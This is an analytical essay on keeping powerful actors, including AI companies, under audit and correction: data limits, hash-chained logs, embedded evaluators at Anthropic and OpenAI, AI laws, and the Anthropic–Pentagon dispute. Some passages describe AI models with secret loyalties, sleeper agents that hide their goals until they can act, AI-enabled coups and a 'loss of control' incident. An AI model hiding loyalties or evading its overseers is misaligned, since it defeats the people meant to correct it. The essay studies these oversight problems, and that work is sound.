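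Some checks also need little understanding, such as a power to shut a system down or a law that expires unless legislators renew it. Rost agrees that sanctions are the most manageable part of accountability, as long as the authority can't evade them. He also considers only one superintelligent system, and accepts that several systems with different goals might check one another. That would help people only if the systems didn't collude and people could tell which one to believe.

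But checks can fail together even when the institution is no more intelligent than the people checking it. Secrecy about the NSA's collection of phone records weakened the surveillance court, Congress and ordinary lawsuits at once, although the judges could have understood the truth if someone had told them.

Rost's argument is mainly about what people can no longer find out about the authority. The authority's knowledge of people is a separate danger, because it can use that knowledge to predict what overseers will check or to pressure them. A very capable system that knew nothing about its overseers could still be impossible to judge, but it would find it harder to deceive or influence them. The conclusion that checks fail together follows if they all depend on one ability or one source of information, and if no check that works without it remains. A gap in knowledge alone doesn't establish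 either condition.

Good intentions matter, because an actor that wants to help will probably do less deliberate harm. Its subjects still have to decide whether to trust it. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that it means well. If a harmful actor could write equally good reports about itself, ten years of good reports would leave that figure at 80 per cent. Now suppose an independent audit would expose a harmful actor half the time and would never wrongly accuse a well-meaning one. After three clean audits, with independent chances of detection, the figure would rise to

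0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³) ≈ 97 per cent

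## What could keep such an actor open to audit and correction

In that example, three clean audits raised people's trust from 80 to 97 per cent, but somebody needed the right to carry them out, and nobody has that right at the welfare agency. The committee could limit what the agency knows, get its own evidence of what the agency does, or make sure someone can still stop it.

### Limiting what the actor knows

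A purpose limit lets an organisation use data only for the reason it collected them, as European data protection law generally requires. Under this rule, the agency could use a prescription record to pay for medicine but not to score a claim for fraud. The rule is weak if the purpose is defined broadly, since a purpose like "preventing fraud" covers almost anything. A later law can also add a purpose, as happened when the US government opened SAVE to checks on voters.

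Deletion also protects people against a future director who ignores the rules, because she can't use records that no longer exist. But it can destroy evidence of what the agency did, as it did when Hoover's secretary destroyed his files. One compromise is to give an outside audit office complete copies of one case in a thousand, chosen at random, before the agency deletes the rest. For nine million households that is 9,000 files, enough to reveal a common abuse but too few to help much in watching the population.

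The agency could also leave records where they are and ask narrow yes-or-no questions. Instead of copying a tax return, it can ask the tax office whether the household earns less than $30,000. It can ask the register of deaths whether a claimant is alive. This preserves most of the benefit of linking databases, but somebody has to limit the questions, because each answer can halve the range of possible incomes. Fifteen questions are enough to find one exact figure among 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

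Encryption can enforce a limit that a director might ignore. Suppose the agency's old files need a key that is split among the agency, a court, the audit office, a privacy regulator and parliament, and any three shares will open them. To open a file improperly, the agency has to persuade two of the other four holders. If each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the agency succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. The protection fails if the government can replace all four holders. The method suits archives better than daily casework, because staff can copy any file they have opened.

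### Outside evaluators in the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack, for example, arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

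Anthropic has largely done what it promised with one evaluator, METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of the three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

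These terms took negotiation. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

OpenAI is giving its assessors narrower access than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces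 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also quotes some reasonable terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

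An earlier review suggests some of what this kind of access can achieve. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR also disagreed with the company in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

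Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged the problem in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. That may be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Because METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions, readers can at least see where they have to rely on its judgement.

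None of these evaluators can make a company change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little effect on the companies' decisions.

### Employees who report problems

The burglars who took FBI files in Media, Pennsylvania, and Edward Snowden broke the law to reveal what official auditors had missed or could not say. Whistleblower laws are meant to get the same kind of information out legally, by giving employees a safe place to take it and forbidding employers to punish them. These laws work badly if employees can't tell beforehand whether a particular conversation is protected.

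In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but staff who are unsure may keep quiet either way. Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee contacts it, which could similarly deter someone with bad news about a manager.

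### Records that are hard to falsify

The agency could log every use of its AI, including who asked for what and how the system answered. To make changes visible, the software adds to each entry a short code, called a hash, computed from that entry and the previous hash. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The agency could hide the change by recomputing all those hashes, so the committee keeps its own copy of the latest hash each day and checks the log against these copies.

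Web browsers rely on similar logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015 Google learned from such a log that the security firm Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google could spot it because the log was public and Google knew which certificates it had asked for.

Auditors can use a log like this to detect changed entries, but not entries that were never made. If US agencies did not log their filtered searches of Section 702 data as searches, as one critic claims, even perfect hashes would not have revealed the omission. The safer design is a database that cannot release a file until it has written the log entry, with outside staff who occasionally request a file and check that their request appears in the log.

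### Checks for hidden loyalties

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it. The data and code matter because a secretly loyal model may behave perfectly in tests. If a company had to log every training run, an auditor could repeat a few randomly chosen stages and see whether they produced nearly the same model. A large unexplained difference would suggest that someone had added something.

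Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, which auditors can use for practice. Forethought still expects hidden loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the company's technology is far ahead of the auditor's. It therefore also wants security that holds even against the company's senior executives, who could otherwise order someone to insert a hidden loyalty and then delete the log. AI that helps with research should refuse to insert such loyalties.

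### Letting the watched watch back

David Brin, a science-fiction writer, proposed a different remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including the ones inside police headquarters. Brin expects the cameras to come anyway and prefers the second city, because the police there have to behave as if someone is watching them.

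The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that the same information is more useful to whoever has more power. If a police officer and a driver exchange names, the officer can use the driver's name to look for a reason to arrest him, while the driver can do very little with the officer's. If the welfare agency's director published her tax returns and diary, a claimant who read them would know a lot about her but still couldn't cut her pay, while she could cut the claimant's benefit.

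Brin's kind of transparency helps when somebody with power will act on what the public sees, as when a prosecutor charges an officer because of a bystander's video. But it also lets neighbours and former partners watch each other. Estonia offers a narrower version that doesn't require people to watch each other. Residents can look up online which public bodies have consulted many of the records about them, and can question a search that seems to have no reason.

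### Keeping the means to stop it

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty, independently of the others. An army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance that all its systems are disloyal. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the systems, the chance that more than half are disloyal falls to about 1 in 2,000. But the chance that at least a quarter are disloyal rises to about 19 per cent, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps most if the loyal systems can and will stop the disloyal ones.

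The report also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Such a rule is meant to restore the check that soldiers provided when they could refuse an order. It will do little if the people who must approve an attack have ten seconds to decide and see only what the system shows them.

Shared access to advanced AI could narrow the gap between the actor and its overseers. If the welfare committee had a system as good as the agency's, it could read the files it no longer has the staff to read. But sharing a dangerous model more widely gives thieves and terrorists more chances to get it, so governments may have to share some abilities with only a few bodies that can check one another.

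Courts can halt the use of a system without knowing how it works. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. It ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because the government would not reveal enough about how the system worked. The government then stopped using SyRI.

SyRI only flagged people for investigation, so payments continued without it. The invented agency's software makes the payments, so a court could safely stop it only if there were another way to make them. The agency could keep enough caseworkers to run one district by hand for a month each year. If the district had 90,000 households and each caseworker could handle 300, the agency would need 300 caseworkers. Like a fire brigade's spare engine, this backup would cost money every year even though the agency might never need it.

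### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A supplier can also refuse to do certain work. A recent test is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which began using the company's Claude models in March 2025. That September the department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

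Anthropic sued over both designations, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and misusing a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. The department argued that a supplier that builds its own limits into a model might make the model fail in an operation the department considers lawful and necessary.

The courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, finding that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic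 does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its work, although the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

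The case shows that the department would not accept a supplier's ban on mass surveillance, not that it was planning any. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the work, so its refusal kept its own models out. Refusal would prevent the surveillance only if every capable supplier refused. If there are five, each independently having a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is about 17 per cent. Having many suppliers protects a government against one disloyal supplier, but also makes it easier to find a willing one. Punishing the first company to refuse could lower the odds further. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic has told the court the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning the Pentagon down.

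The department also has a point that applies well beyond this case. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can switch off an army's software for good reasons could also abuse that power. A court-enforced law against mass surveillance would be a better safeguard than a clause in a supplier's terms, because it would bind every supplier and voters could change it.

### Laws and promises at the end of 2026

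The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest powers over general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little record of how well they work. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover some of the actors in this scenario.

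California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It protects employees who manage these risks as their job if they report a danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws depend mainly on what the company reports.

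A state can also sue under its ordinary powers. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it didn't choose to publish, though it usually comes after the harm.

| Law or promise | Can outsiders gather their own evidence? | Can they compel a change? |
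|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission can test models | Yes, including withdrawal of a model |
| California's SB 53 | Little, apart from employees' reports | Fines, through the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Little, since companies report on themselves | Fines, through the courts |
| White House accord | Only if the company invites them | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with some areas closed | No |
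| Assessors at OpenAI | Partly, within an agreed scope | No |

The White House accord that the leading American AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so a company can abandon it more easily than it could a legal obligation. The accord does seem to have had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cite it when announcing their evaluators. But neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop anything.

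### Who audits the auditor

An auditor with real access becomes knowledgeable and powerful too. METR's staff at Anthropic know things about unreleased models that rivals would pay for, and what they say could damage the company before it sells shares. Anthropic withholds its model designs partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

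Money can bias an auditor in the company's favour. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. The two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to please the company, which can decline to invite it back.

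A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

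AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose the auditors. Repeat checks would be harder than putting a second probe in the same chimney, because two competent teams can read the same AI records and disagree. Both teams may also rely on AI to read the records, and if they use the same agents, the second team could repeat the first team's mistakes. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and too much material to read themselves. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

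Institutions could check one another, which would avoid an endless chain of auditors. The welfare committee could check the audit office, a court could hear complaints against the committee, and the audit office could inspect the court's accounts. An auditor has less to gain from abusing its position if it sees only the evidence it needs and can't itself order a change. But someone else then has to act on its findings, which was the committee's original difficulty.

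### Building the safeguards early

Forethought wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because a leader who already had such AI might use it to block new limits. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards before seizing power. But one person cannot remove a legislature's oversight alone, and people who never see an easy opportunity to seize power may never think of trying. Leaders who don't yet know which of them will become most powerful also have a reason to agree to limits on whoever does.

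The argument against acting early is that people may build the wrong safeguards. A legislature that had written detailed rules for chatbots in 2023 might have missed agents that break into other companies' systems. Late correction is also possible, as when Congress restrained the FBI after almost 40 years.

One compromise is to agree on the safeguards now and apply them when a system crosses some threshold. But well-informed parties can disagree about whether a system has crossed it, as METR and Anthropic did over the same models, even though Anthropic had defined its early warning sign in advance. An actor that decides for itself when the threshold applies can delay the safeguards, so somebody else should decide, or the safeguards should apply unless the actor proves that they aren't needed.

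Some safeguards need little foresight. The committee could have given the agency's scoring software a five-year licence in its first year, when caseworkers still handled claims and the agency had no hold over anyone. The director would then have to win a vote to keep the software, and a committee that had received only summaries could decline to renew the licence. The committee could still pass such a rule in the tenth year, but the agency would warn, correctly, that payments might stop because there were no trained caseworkers to take over.
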